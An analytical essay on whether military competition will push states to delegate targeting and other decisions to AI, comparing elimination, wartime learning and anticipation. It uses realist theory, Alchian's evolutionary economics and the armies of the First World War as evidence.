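# Elimination and Wartime Learning: Two Ways Military Rivalry Could Push States to Delegate to AI

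## What it means for rivalry to push states to delegate to AI

Military delegation means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, such as where to look for a target, which target to strike or whether to strike at all. Armed forces automated parts of their work long before artificial intelligence (AI), but AI widens the range of decisions they could delegate, and many writers on its risks think rivalry will leave them little choice. These writers argue that states compete for security, and that AI already works faster than people at some military tasks and may come to do many of them better. They conclude that a state that keeps people in charge will fall behind one that does not, and that every state will eventually delegate.

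In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument as part of a larger thesis that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states in small steps, without a sudden machine takeover. They write that countries that rely on humans for defence might be at a "significant disadvantage" against countries willing to give AI more power. In their summary, they say more bluntly that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced" by those who do not.

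It is fairly clear how a firm could be displaced. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that keep strict human oversight and become uncompetitive, and an uncompetitive company can go bankrupt. A state has no obvious equivalent. It might lose a war and its independence, or it might survive as a weaker power. Its own people might also replace the minister who resisted, in which case the state would carry on. Kulveit and colleagues do not say which of these they mean. The choice matters because getting from "might find themselves at a disadvantage" to "will be displaced" requires an argument about what happens to disadvantaged states.

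Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US national laboratory, have since narrowed the thesis to armed forces. Their paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an AI arms race, military leaders who compare human-controlled systems with faster and possibly cheaper AI "will inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators. They add that refusing a superior system may look irresponsible on national security grounds. In this account, states delegate because their military leaders judge AI to be better, not because they have been invaded. Fujimoto and Benz do not say what happens to a country whose leaders prefer human-controlled systems, so it is hard to see why the conclusion is inevitable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has the same gap. It claims that when one country develops military AI, others feel they must match it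 quickly, which may be true, but a government could be wrong to feel that way.

### Two ways for a practice to spread

Suppose five of ten rival states let machines choose targets. The other five are laggards, meaning states that have not adopted a practice their rivals use to military advantage. One of the delegating states attacks a laggard. In one version, the attacker wins outright and annexes the laggard. In the other, the laggard nearly loses, delegates in desperation, and survives.

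The share of states that delegate rises in both versions, from half to five in nine after the annexation, or to six in ten after the narrow escape. The annexation raises the share only by removing one laggard, and the four that remain run their armies as they did before. After the narrow escape, a government that used to keep people in charge now delegates.

The annexation is an example of elimination, in which a practice spreads because rivals destroy or absorb the states that lack it. Elimination requires state death, meaning that a state loses its independence to another state, permanently or temporarily. The narrow escape is an example of wartime learning, in which a practice spreads because armed forces adopt it while fighting and survive. In 2015 the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who doubts that either mechanism explains much about how states have changed, called them Darwinian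 and Lamarckian selection. In Darwin's theory, a population can change even if no individual animal does, because badly adapted animals leave fewer offspring. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought an animal could acquire a trait during its life and pass it on.

Elimination has much effect only if states die fairly often, and die because they lagged rather than because they were small or had dangerous neighbours. Wartime learning doesn't require any state to die, but it does require an army that can work out during a war why it is losing, and then has the time and the factories to respond.

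Writers on AI seldom separate elimination from wartime learning. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote an academic study of whether technology drives history, does so loosely and almost in passing. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he responded to the old line that technology merely opens a door by saying that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group uses a technology to its advantage, he argued, the pressure on the others will make them either adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group. Losing resources is broader than elimination, since a state can lose a province or a market and survive. Adopting a technology under pressure is also broader than wartime learning, since a rival can force a state to adopt something without going to war.

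### Change before any war

Dafoe's main historical case is of that last kind. In Dafoe's telling, Japan's Tokugawa rulers had let the country's firearms lapse for some two centuries when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with American steamships. Perry demonstrated the ships' cannon and promised to come back with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set about learning Western industry as fast as it could. The outside pressure is plain, which is why Dafoe finds the case compelling. But no foreign power conquered Japan. Perry's visit was a threat rather than a war, and the Japanese could see from it what a war would bring.

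This third possibility is anticipation, in which states adopt a practice in peacetime because of what a future war might bring, whether by planning or by copying others. It may well be the most common of the three. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe grants that wars are rare when one looks at history close up, and that much of the effect of competition comes through people who have internalised the threat. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers find the bad wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another and watching them crash.

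*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, argues that countries adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that the level of competition among states affects how willing leaders are to pass policies that speed adoption. This supports the general idea that rivalry could push states to delegate to AI, but the claim is about technology at large and leaves open whether delegating life-and-death decisions would spread in the same way as railways or telephones.

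Anticipation is easy to confuse with elimination because fear of elimination can drive it even when no state is destroyed. A minister who warns that the country must automate or perish is predicting elimination, but if the army automates because of the warning, that is anticipation. The two mechanisms can spread different practices. When a practice does lead to conquest, it is one that wins wars. Peacetime planners have only forecasts, which can be wrong, so they may buy something useless because a rival has bought it, or pass over something that would have saved them.

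American policy in 2026 is a clear official example. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) set up a group of leading AI projects, each due for a first demonstration by users within six months. It also ordered every military department and combatant command to name, within 30 days, at least three projects of its own to follow close behind. The reasoning, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", so "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their makers intend. The quoted lines base the case for haste on a forecast about rivals and cite no battle that the United States lost for lack of AI.

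### How much a state hands over

Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "giving more power to AI" covers very different acts, and rivalry might push a state into some of them but not others. This section separates three degrees of delegation.

At the lowest level of delegation, AI only advises. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the American plan for linking sensors and commanders across all the services, as using AI mainly in this way, to take in and sort information so that a commander can decide sooner. Even this hands some decisions to the software, because cutting a thousand reports to ten determines what the commander will not see, a choice an intelligence officer used to make. How much this matters depends on whether the person receiving the advice still feels free to disagree. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles.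 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to report such warnings to the leadership, correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could leave room for that kind of disobedience.

At the middle degree of delegation, the machine carries out a person's choice. The standard example is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has picked. The pilot still decides whether to kill. Fujimoto and Benz say defence contractors have already built software that assigns tasks to drones automatically. This software belongs at the middle degree if an officer has chosen the targets beforehand, and at a higher degree if not.

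At the highest degree of delegation, the machine selects the target or decides when to strike, and no person confirms the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to secure nuclear retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating a launch decision. Rules that leaders fix in advance are harder to classify. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a world in which politicians program their red lines into fleets of border drones, which escalate automatically when someone crosses a line. Although humans wrote the rules in this scenario, the machine makes the decision that starts the war when it judges that a particular aircraft has broken one.

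States may move gradually from one degree of delegation to the next. In the same scenario, human operators at first command the drones remotely, and control passes to AI as the software gets better at directing very large groups at once. Fujimoto and Benz expect something similar: as AI takes on more, operations become too opaque and complex for people to oversee meaningfully. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence. An army's purchase of terminal guidance shows that rivalry can make it give up steering the weapon, but not that rivalry will make it give up choosing the target.

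### Why the mechanism matters

Even if the share of states that delegate to AI rises under every mechanism, it matters which one is at work, partly because they differ in timing. Elimination can raise the share only as fast as states cease to exist. Wartime learning happens in bursts, during wars, and probably more in long wars than in short ones. Anticipation can start or stop as soon as a government changes its policy.

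Which states delegate also depends on the mechanism. Under elimination, no state needs to change its practice, because the early adopters are the ones that survive. If armies learn by fighting, one should look first at countries at war, especially those doing badly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to "weaker states that are losing ground". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that a long war wears down a fragile state's institutions, and that its government may put AI into intelligence, coordination and decision-making jobs for which it no longer has people, while shortages and haste push safety aside. This could happen even if the enemy has not delegated. They call this part of their work speculative, and note that armies also like weapons that behave predictably, which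 works against delegation. Anticipation, by contrast, favours states with money and planning staffs, which may be at peace.

A state can also show restraint by keeping people in charge when it could do otherwise. Fujimoto and Benz think rivals might each do well to insist that the other side keep humans in control of its forces, since fully autonomous systems could be more dangerous to everyone than an adversary's officers. Governments have not got that far. In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended without opening negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons. Magnus Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and governments settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"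 of uncertain legal status.

For now, a state that wants to hold back from delegating to AI must do so without a binding treaty. If rivals destroy states that lag behind, holding back is close to suicidal, and it doesn't keep delegation rare, because the states that survive are the ones that delegated. If the pressure comes mostly from anticipation, it depends on what governments believe about one another, and inspections or open testing might ease it before any treaty exists. If armies can learn in time, a government can keep people in charge during peacetime and start delegating when a war shows that it needs to, though it would have to accept whatever it loses in the opening months.

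## The view that states which lag are destroyed

Economics offers the clearest statement of how competition can change a population without changing anybody's mind. Textbooks in 1950 explained what firms do by assuming that managers maximise profit, and critics objected that managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection. A manager who cannot foresee the result of a decision faces a spread of possible profits for each option, so no option counts as the one that maximises profit. But Alchian thought economists could still predict much of what happens, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

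Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even if none of the travellers knew about the petrol, because drivers on the other roads will soon run out of fuel. If someone then moves the petrol supplies to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route.

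This also limits what anyone can learn by asking managers for their reasons. If wages rise, every businessman might tell a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Alchian points out that they may all be telling the truth and the average firm will still come to use less labour, because the firms that use the most have higher costs and are more likely to close. Similarly, delegation could spread among armed forces even if no defence minister were ever persuaded to adopt it.

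*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early intellectual life, traces his interest in uncertainty to work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force.

### From firms to states

Kenneth Waltz applied this kind of argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism. Neorealists start from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to look after itself, much as firms do in a market. Waltz thought this made states alike through selection and socialization. Through selection, states that follow successful practices tend to rise and the others "fall by the wayside". Through socialization, which doesn't require any state to be destroyed, states change their behaviour because of how others treat them and what they see others do. Waltz's example is Soviet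 Russia, whose leaders at first scorned ordinary diplomacy but by the Genoa conference of 1922 were telling their delegation to moderate its language.

Elimination is the harshest form of the selection Waltz describes. A great power that drops to the second rank also loses out under this selection, but it survives and can still change its army.

John Mearsheimer, another realist, explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz relied heavily on selection. Waltz said at a 2008 conference in his honour that he disliked the word "rationality". On Mearsheimer's reading, Waltz expects states to ignore the balance of power quite often, and to suffer when they do. Mearsheimer's own theory assumes that great powers are rational and have a strong reason to fear conquest, because a conquered state cannot pursue any of its other aims. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he adds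 that conquest can pay. A victor can tax the defeated population, take over its industry and conscript its men. For example, about half of the soldiers in the main French force that invaded Russia in 1812 were not French. These gains give winners a motive to absorb losers, and so eliminate them, rather than merely beat them.

Barry Posen applied the argument to one military practice in a 1993 article on nationalism and the mass army. From 1793 revolutionary France conscripted men in very large numbers and could replace its losses, which the smaller professional armies of its neighbours found hard to match. Posen argues that other states had to copy the mass army, along with the schooling and nationalist propaganda that made conscripts willing to fight, and that states which fail to imitate are unlikely to survive. The closest parallel claim about AI would be that states which keep people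 choosing targets are unlikely to survive. Posen's evidence that states copied the mass army is stronger than his evidence that states were destroyed for failing to copy it. Prussia, a central case in the article, lost disastrously to Napoleon in 1806 and gave up about half its territory, but it survived and built a mass army of its own.

### How war favoured larger states

The fullest historical version of the view comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state and the state made war". Tilly wanted to know why the city-states, empires, bishoprics and leagues of towns of medieval Europe gave way almost everywhere to large national states. His answer is a loop, and *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) describes it along with the military history behind it.

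The loop starts with a rise in the cost of war. From the early fourteenth century, massed infantry and archers began to beat armoured cavalry, at Courtrai and later at Agincourt. A foot soldier cost much less than a knight, whose armour and horse took, by some calculations, the labour of 500 commoners, but the new armies needed so many more men that the total cost rose. Feudal service usually lasted only forty days a year, so rulers also had to pay their troops. Siege guns, which helped the Ottomans take Constantinople in 1453, then added to the cost, as did the expensive new fortifications that cities built to withstand them.

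To meet these costs, rulers had to extract men, money and supplies from unwilling people. That took officials, tax records and some bargaining with the wealthy, and these arrangements outlasted the wars that prompted them. The revenue paid for a stronger army, which could seize territory and gain more people to tax. Neighbouring rulers then faced a larger rival and had to raise more revenue themselves, which led to another war. Spruyt notes that many great powers spent the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries either fighting or ready to fight, with hardly a break.

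In a passage quoted by a 2013 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, Tilly says the states that came out ahead could draw on a large rural population, capitalists and a fairly commercial economy. They could field standing armies, and they "set the terms for war". Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He also faults rival explanations for assuming that rulers meant to build large centralised states. He argues that rulers were mostly trying to pay for the next campaign, which puts them in roughly the position of Alchian's travellers.

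Elimination accounts for only part of this loop. It operates when one state takes another's territory, but a king who sets up a tax office changes his own state, either during a war or in preparation for one. Tilly mentions "war and preparation for war" together in his summary. The spread of the national state is therefore evidence for some mixture of elimination, wartime learning and anticipation, and the loop alone does not show how much each contributed.

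Historians have also questioned whether war came first. Spruyt reports that Joseph Strayer and others found successful royal administration in Norman and French lands in the thirteenth century, before the big changes in weapons. Tilly compares early states to protection rackets, in which subjects pay whoever protects them most efficiently. If subjects cared only about efficiency, many warlords should have become kings, but few did, and dynasties lasted a long time. The Duck of Minerva post defends Tilly but warns against reducing his theory to "more war, more state". Some early medieval rulers paid their armed horsemen in land, and so gave away the power they were fighting to keep. Military pressure can therefore push states towards quite different arrangements, depending on what they have to pay with. A state under pressure could likewise respond with more conscripts, a new ally or a nuclear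 weapon instead of delegating to AI.

### Which technologies a society can refuse

Allan Dafoe's 2015 study of technological determinism extends the argument from kinds of state to kinds of technology. Determinists hold that technology shapes society, while constructivists hold that people and institutions shape technology. Dafoe suggests that each can be right, depending mainly on scale. At a small scale, engineers, officials and customers make choices, and they could have made others. Over long periods and many societies, competition determines which of those choices last. Under what Dafoe calls "military–economic adaptationism", military and economic competition confines societies and their technologies to certain paths, because societies that leave those paths lose ground to rivals.

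On this view, a society can refuse a useful technology only while no rival can exploit the refusal. Japan's Tokugawa rulers could neglect firearms for two centuries while no foreign power challenged them. The theory is therefore most useful for the long run and for technologies that give a big advantage. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular government can keep people in charge of targeting for the next ten years, which is usually what people arguing about military AI want to know.

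### What elimination would require of AI

For rivals to weed out the states that do not delegate, four things have to be true:

1. Delegation gives a large military advantage.
2. Delegating states and laggards fight each other often, and the wars are decisive.
3. The winners absorb the losers.
4. States stick to their practice from one war to the next.

Many people believe that AI will give a large advantage. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), takes the remark as a sign that this conviction is spreading across many countries. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe make a more careful case in *Engines of Power*. They argue that the deepest military effects of technology arguably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine,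 electricity and the computer, rather than from single weapons such as the aircraft carrier, and they expect AI to belong in this group. However, they also find that such effects arrive late and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. The delay gives laggards time to catch up. And if industry wins the war, the victor's decision to let machines choose targets may have contributed little to the victory. An army could get most of the benefit of AI from supply, repair and intelligence while officers still chose every target.

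The advantage must also be large compared with luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once its players are even again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, though the game takes no skill. Alchian warns that long survival proves nothing until one knows how many started and what risks they ran. With fewer than two hundred states, and only a handful of wars between delegating states and laggards, a few lucky victories could make delegation look decisive when it was not.

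A state's survival also depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. Alchian observes that a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If no state delegates to AI, keeping people in charge puts no state at a disadvantage, however good the machines might have been. States can be eliminated for not delegating only after at least one state has tried it.

Absorption matters because the victor gains the loser's people and factories as well as removing its government. Suppose again that five of ten equally sized rival states delegate. When one of the five annexes a laggard, the share of people living in delegating states rises from 50% to 60%, and the victor enters its next war with twice the population. If the victor instead installs a friendly government and withdraws, the defeated country may keep its old army and habits.

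A rough calculation shows how demanding these conditions are together. Suppose that 20 of 200 equal-sized states delegate, that delegating states never lose a war, and that no state ever changes its practice. To make up nine-tenths of all states, the delegating states would have to destroy all but two of the 180 laggards. This would take about 450 years if they destroyed 1% of the remaining laggards each year, and nearly 90 years at 5%. Counting people instead of states roughly halves these times, provided the victors absorb everyone they defeat. Elimination alone therefore works quickly only if states are destroyed at a very high rate.

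This view assumes that states stick to their practice, but a government can quickly reverse its policy on autonomous weapons. If laggards delegate as soon as they feel threatened, rivals have few laggards left to destroy. If delegating states put officers back in charge after each war, the next war no longer separates them from the laggards. The circumstances that reward delegation also have to persist. If an enemy learns to jam or deceive autonomous weapons, war starts to favour a different practice.

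### An argument that needs no foresight

Where the conditions do hold, the argument's main attraction is that it requires very little of governments. Peacetime trials are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and ministers hear exaggerated claims from manufacturers and their own services. A theory in which states delegate because they correctly judge AI to be better must explain how they manage this. Fujimoto and Benz, who think military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, face this difficulty. On the elimination view, leaders need not reach any conclusion about AI. Some states will delegate because it is fashionable, some because they are short of recruits and some by mistake, and if delegation wins wars, those states will be the ones that survive.

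The surviving practice may not be a good one. Alchian stresses that successful actions emerge from those that people tried, which may not include the best. A practice that wins wars may also be bad for the people who live under the winner.

### The reply that threats are enough

The obvious objection is that "few states die; many firms do", a point Waltz made before the critics did. Waltz would have bet on countries, "perhaps even" Uganda, over Ford and IBM to still be around in a hundred years.

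Holders of the view reply that states need not be destroyed often, because the threat of destruction disciplines the survivors. An essay from Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours a restrained foreign policy, makes this argument in neorealist terms. States that fail to compete face threats and demands, and they try to do better next time. The essay's most striking example is Germany, which had not been invaded itself but finally committed to NATO's goal for military spending after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

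This is a reasonable account of why Germany changed course, but it describes anticipation. The German government watched a war it was not fighting and changed its policy in peacetime. Under anticipation, as under wartime learning, a government has to notice the danger, work out which practice would help and find the means to adopt it. Elimination was attractive as an explanation because it required none of these steps. However much learning depends on the fear of destruction, fear alone does not show a government what to change.

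Neorealists themselves have moved in this direction. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extends Waltz's theory to explain why countries copy one another's military systems. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, starts from the neorealist claim that states must balance against rivals and emulate them or risk elimination, but observes that they do not always emulate promptly. Drawing on six great powers over three centuries, Taliaferro argues that states under the same threat may respond differently because some can extract more resources from their societies than others. This ability depends on a state's institutions, nationalism and ideology.

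Alchian made a similar addition in 1950. After showing that firms could in principle succeed by pure chance, Alchian brought back managers who imitate and experiment, but was not especially hopeful about either. Imitators copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may not be what made them succeed. Experiment works poorly when conditions keep changing, because a manager cannot tell whether a better result came from the new method or the new conditions. A defence minister who sees a neighbour fall to an army with autonomous drones likewise has to work out whether the army won because of the drones' autonomy, their number, or the neighbour's lack of allies.

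## The view that armies learn while fighting and survive

Unlike that minister, an army that is itself at war can try a change, see the result and try again. In *Military Adaptation in War*, the military historian Murray starts from this difference. A peacetime staff has time to think but no enemy to test its ideas against, while a wartime staff gets evidence from each battle but has very little time. The lack of time is one reason the political scientist Stephen Rosen considers war a poor moment to innovate. Murray adds that the evidence from battle helps only if the army identifies the lesson and then learns it, and he calls this a major "if".

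An army can learn during a war only if it keeps fighting long enough to change, though it need not win. Murray thinks such learning was rare before the mid-nineteenth century. Until then, European tactics changed slowly, usually because of a few gifted generals. Industrial weapons then began to develop so quickly that armies had to revise their methods during a war.

### From a failed attack to a new practice

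Lupfer (1981), in *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, a study for the US Army, divides the German army's learning in the First World War into nine stages, from perceiving a need for change to refining the result. If one merges some of these and adds the enemy, the process has six steps:

1. An attack or a defence fails, or succeeds at too high a price.
2. Someone notices, and blames the army's methods rather than the weather or bad luck.
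3. Units try alternatives.
4. Senior commanders choose one and make it official.
5. The army teaches it to the whole force, including units that preferred the old way, and supplies whatever equipment it needs.
6. The enemy copies the new practice or finds an answer to it, and the process starts again.

The second step, recognising that the army is failing, is often hard. In *Detecting the need for change*, Hunzeker and Harkness (2020) complain that most research on wartime learning takes this step for granted. Soldiers at the front see the losses, but they can rarely tell a bad method from bad luck. Headquarters receives more reports than anyone can read, and many contradict each other. Hunzeker and Harkness therefore think an army needs a small group to filter the reports before they reach a commander. The group should include specialists and people fresh from the fighting, its members must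 be able to criticise senior officers safely, and its findings must go to someone with the power to act.

The idea comes from a small British campaign against insurgents in the Southern Cameroons in 1960–61, which showed that an army may know exactly what is wrong and still not change. The British battalion there learned that insurgents were escaping its raids by crossing the border, that information from prisoners went stale because there were too few translators, and that a rule against firing first made surprise impossible. After fifteen months the British government withdrew its troops instead of fixing these problems.

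Hunzeker and Harkness count an army as having adapted only when the command responsible for winning the war changes its practice, because in any large army somebody is trying something new, whether or not the existing methods work. By that standard, if one brigade tries out a drone that picks its own targets, the army is experimenting with delegation but has not adopted it.

Murray thinks armies have an inherent difficulty with the fourth and fifth steps. They drill recruits to obey because disciplined units hold together under fire, but to change, they also need subordinates who will tell a general that the methods are wrong. Murray finds that most armies try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting, and adapt only after great losses. Bad peacetime habits can also carry over into war. Britain's Royal Air Force failed to deal with the problem of finding targets, let alone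 hitting them, both before the Second World War and in its early years.

### Assessment, command and training

In his book *Dying to Learn*, Michael Hunzeker, a political scientist and Iraq war veteran, tries to explain why some armies get through these steps faster than others. Officers tend to think that decentralisation helps an army change by giving people the freedom to try things. Scholars reply that the same freedom lets people ignore changes they dislike. Hunzeker told Filipoff in an interview about the book, also titled *Dying to Learn*, that both are right about different tasks, and that an army can allow freedom in one task while keeping strict control over another. His theory has three variables.

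Assessment is the army's ability to judge its own methods. It is strong when the army has a unit of rigorously trained analysts who can reach the highest commanders and are free to take unpopular positions.

Command is how much authority over the fighting senior officers leave to their subordinates. Hunzeker predicts that a moderate amount works best, because junior officers with too little cannot experiment or argue, and those with too much can refuse to adopt what worked elsewhere.

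Training, as a variable, is the degree to which one authority controls how soldiers learn their job. Hunzeker measures it by oversight, enforcement and how few places soldiers are trained in. For training, he predicts that more central control is always better. If many schools and front-line units each teach their own version, the new method loses accuracy as it is passed on, and instructors who dislike it can keep teaching the old one. In principle, it would be best to train the whole army at one time in one place.

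Individual commanders play little part in Hunzeker's theory. He accepts that they matter, but points out that nobody can predict which of them will back the right change, and that some armies seem to learn better than others even as their leaders change.

### Three armies in the same deadlock

Hunzeker tests the theory on the British, French and German armies on the Western Front between 1914 and 1918. He calls the front the nearest thing in war to a "natural laboratory", according to *Dying to Learn*, The Defence Horizon Journal's review of his book. The three armies had broadly similar designs and faced the same conditions, so differences in how fast they learned are easier to trace to how they organised themselves.

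None of the armies had prepared for the war they ended up fighting, although their officers had studied the recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria and argued about what firepower would do. By the end of 1914, trenches ran from Switzerland to the Channel. Lupfer explains why attacks on them kept failing. A bombardment might kill hundreds of defenders, but a few surviving machine guns could stop the infantry that followed. If the attackers got through, their telephone lines broke and they soon moved beyond the range of their own heavy guns, which could not follow quickly over ground the shells had torn up. The defenders still had intact roads and cables, so they could bring up reserves faster than the attackers could.

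All three armies worked towards the same three solutions. The first was a new way of assaulting a trench, in which small groups with light machine guns and grenades went round strongpoints instead of advancing in a line of riflemen. The second was combined arms, which meant coordinating the infantry's movements with artillery fire, and later with tanks and aircraft. The third was elastic defence in depth, in which an army held its front line thinly, let the attackers advance until they were worn down, and then counterattacked with stronger forces held behind the line.

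### How long the German army took

The German army began experimenting with assault tactics in March 1915, when it set up a trial unit of combat engineers. The unit's first attack failed. In August, Captain Willy Rohr took over and reorganised it into small squads with a mix of weapons, including flamethrowers and light artillery. Neighbouring units asked for lessons, so in December 1915 Rohr started a one-week course. In May 1916 Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, ordered the armies in the west to send junior leaders to Rohr for a fortnight. Erich Ludendorff, who in effect took over from Falkenhayn that August, had Rohr's battalion and others like it teach the rest of the army. The manual for a general offensive, *The Attack in Position Warfare*, came out in January 1918.

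German defence started from a rule that troops should hold whatever ground they could. In June 1915 the high command published a selection of lessons from the front, which kept the rule but advised building a second line as insurance. Some staff officers wanted to go further after reading a captured French document about thinly held outposts with reserves behind them. Falkenhayn did not, and on the Somme in 1916 British guns killed large numbers of Germans packed into the front trenches. Ludendorff's staff met at Cambrai on 8 September 1916 to begin work on a new doctrine, and issued it as a manual on 1 December. Schools for senior officers opened in February and March 1917, and the first big Allied offensive of the year tested the new defence on 9 April.

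Georg Bruchmüller, a retired artilleryman whom the army had recalled, was the important figure for combined arms. In the spring of 1916, on the eastern front, he persuaded a superior to replace the usual long bombardment with a short and very accurate one. By March 1918 Ludendorff had spread the method to the western front. Another artillery officer, Captain Pulkowsky, had by then taught some 6,000 officers and sergeants to hit a target without firing ranging shots, which several headquarters had insisted was impossible.

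| Practice | First trial or advice | Manual | Next major campaign | From first step to manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault tactics | March 1915 | January 1918 | March 1918 | 34 months |
| Short, accurate bombardment | Spring 1916 | January 1918 | March 1918 | About 21 months |
| Elastic defence in depth | June 1915 | December 1916 | April 1917 | 18 months |

The figure for assault tactics probably overstates how slow the army was. Rohr's course was running within nine months of the first trial, and Germany was on the defensive in the west for most of the next two years, so it had no pressing need for an attack manual. The delay on defence is harder to excuse, because men were dying in the front trenches throughout.

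In changing its defence, the army spent most of the time noticing the problem and choosing a response. About 15 of the 22 months between the advice of June 1915 and the battle of April 1917 had passed before the high command began writing a new doctrine. It then took 84 days to produce the manual and another 129 to retrain and reorganise the army before the Allies attacked. Preparing for the 1918 offensive was just as fast, taking 130 days from the decision to attack to the attack.

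These dates give mixed evidence for Hunzeker's claim that structure matters more than leaders. Rohr's experiments, the first course and the order to send junior leaders to it all came under Falkenhayn, although Ludendorff usually gets the credit for storm-troop tactics. But Falkenhayn blocked the elastic defence, and the army had a manual for it about three months after he left. Lupfer gives Ludendorff much of the credit for this change, especially for listening. When Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, one of the army's best defensive tacticians, objected that the manual let front-line troops fall back too easily, Ludendorff published the objection in an official training directive.

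The new defence also let officers at the front make more of the decisions. German experience showed that a counterattack worked only in the short period before the attackers had settled in, so the manual forbade officers to wait for permission. The commander of the front battalion took control of any reinforcements that entered his sector, even if the officer leading them outranked him. Many German officers worried that the hastily trained replacements of 1916 could not handle so much independence. A modern army might extend this reasoning and let a machine choose targets because a person would choose too late, although the Germans were giving the decision to someone who knew the ground and could use judgement.

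### Why Britain took longer

The British army's tactics at one stage regressed. Hunzeker and Harkness report that its units experimented with flexible assault tactics in 1914 and early 1915, but by the middle of 1915 most were attacking in successive straight lines. Artillery was supposed to destroy the defenders, and the infantry would walk in behind it, keeping to the gunners' timetable. At Loos, that autumn, the British lost 43,000 men, nearly four times as many as the Germans, for almost no ground. On the first day of the Somme, in July 1916, they suffered nearly 58,000 casualties. Some units started experimenting again immediately, but General Headquarters, which ran the British war on the Western Front, seems to have concluded mainly that it should plan attacks even more carefully.

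Hunzeker and Harkness attribute much of this to how information reached headquarters. In 1914 the British General Staff had fewer than 450 officers for an army of nearly 250,000, and over the next two years the force in France grew from six divisions to seventy. Divisions and corps each used their own reporting forms. Twelve different divisions passed through a single corps in 1916, so staffs had little chance to learn one another's habits. Headquarters stopped sending its senior staff officers on tours at the front because too many were getting killed. From October 1914 the army circulated pamphlets of advice from the front, but nobody separated the good ideas from the bad before they went out.

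In February 1917 headquarters set up a Training Branch, which brought staff officers and front-line commanders together in working groups to revise the army's doctrine. That month headquarters also issued a pamphlet, SS 143, which told every unit to organise its infantry into platoons that each combined all the infantry's weapons. A platoon with its own light machine guns and rifle grenades could keep moving when the artillery support failed. Hunzeker and Harkness argue that the branch helped headquarters see what was wrong with its tactics, though they do not credit it with the whole change. The timing suggests that the branch played a smaller role than they give it. It could hardly have prompted the thinking behind a pamphlet issued in the month it began work, and the losses on the Somme may well have led to both. The branch more plausibly helped to spread the new methods.

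A rival explanation is that the British lacked guns and shells until at least 1916, and that no change in tactics would have helped before then. Hunzeker and Harkness answer that the French army was much better supplied from the start and still got stuck. They also ask why the British rewrote their doctrine in the last two years of the war if shells were all they had needed. These are good reasons to think that shells were not enough, but they do not show what better tactics could have achieved without them, since an army can know what it needs to do and still have to wait for the munitions to do it.

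Hunzeker attributes the delay to training. British units were used to training themselves after decades of service scattered around the empire. The army did not fully centralise training until the middle of 1918, more than a year after SS 143 and a few months before the end of the war.

### Why the French case is disputed

In Hunzeker's account, the French army never fully centralised its training, particularly in the infantry. It did have ideas for changing its tactics. The French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, warned against crowding the front line as early as January 1915, but his subordinates were as reluctant as the Germans to thin it out. After leading an attack in May 1915, a French captain named André Laffargue wrote a pamphlet recommending a sudden, deep assault in which the first wave bypassed strongpoints and left them to the men behind. The French army printed it for information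 only, and the British did not translate it. German troops captured a copy in the summer of 1916, and their army immediately translated it and issued it to units. Lupfer thinks the Germans put more of Laffargue's ideas into practice than the French did.

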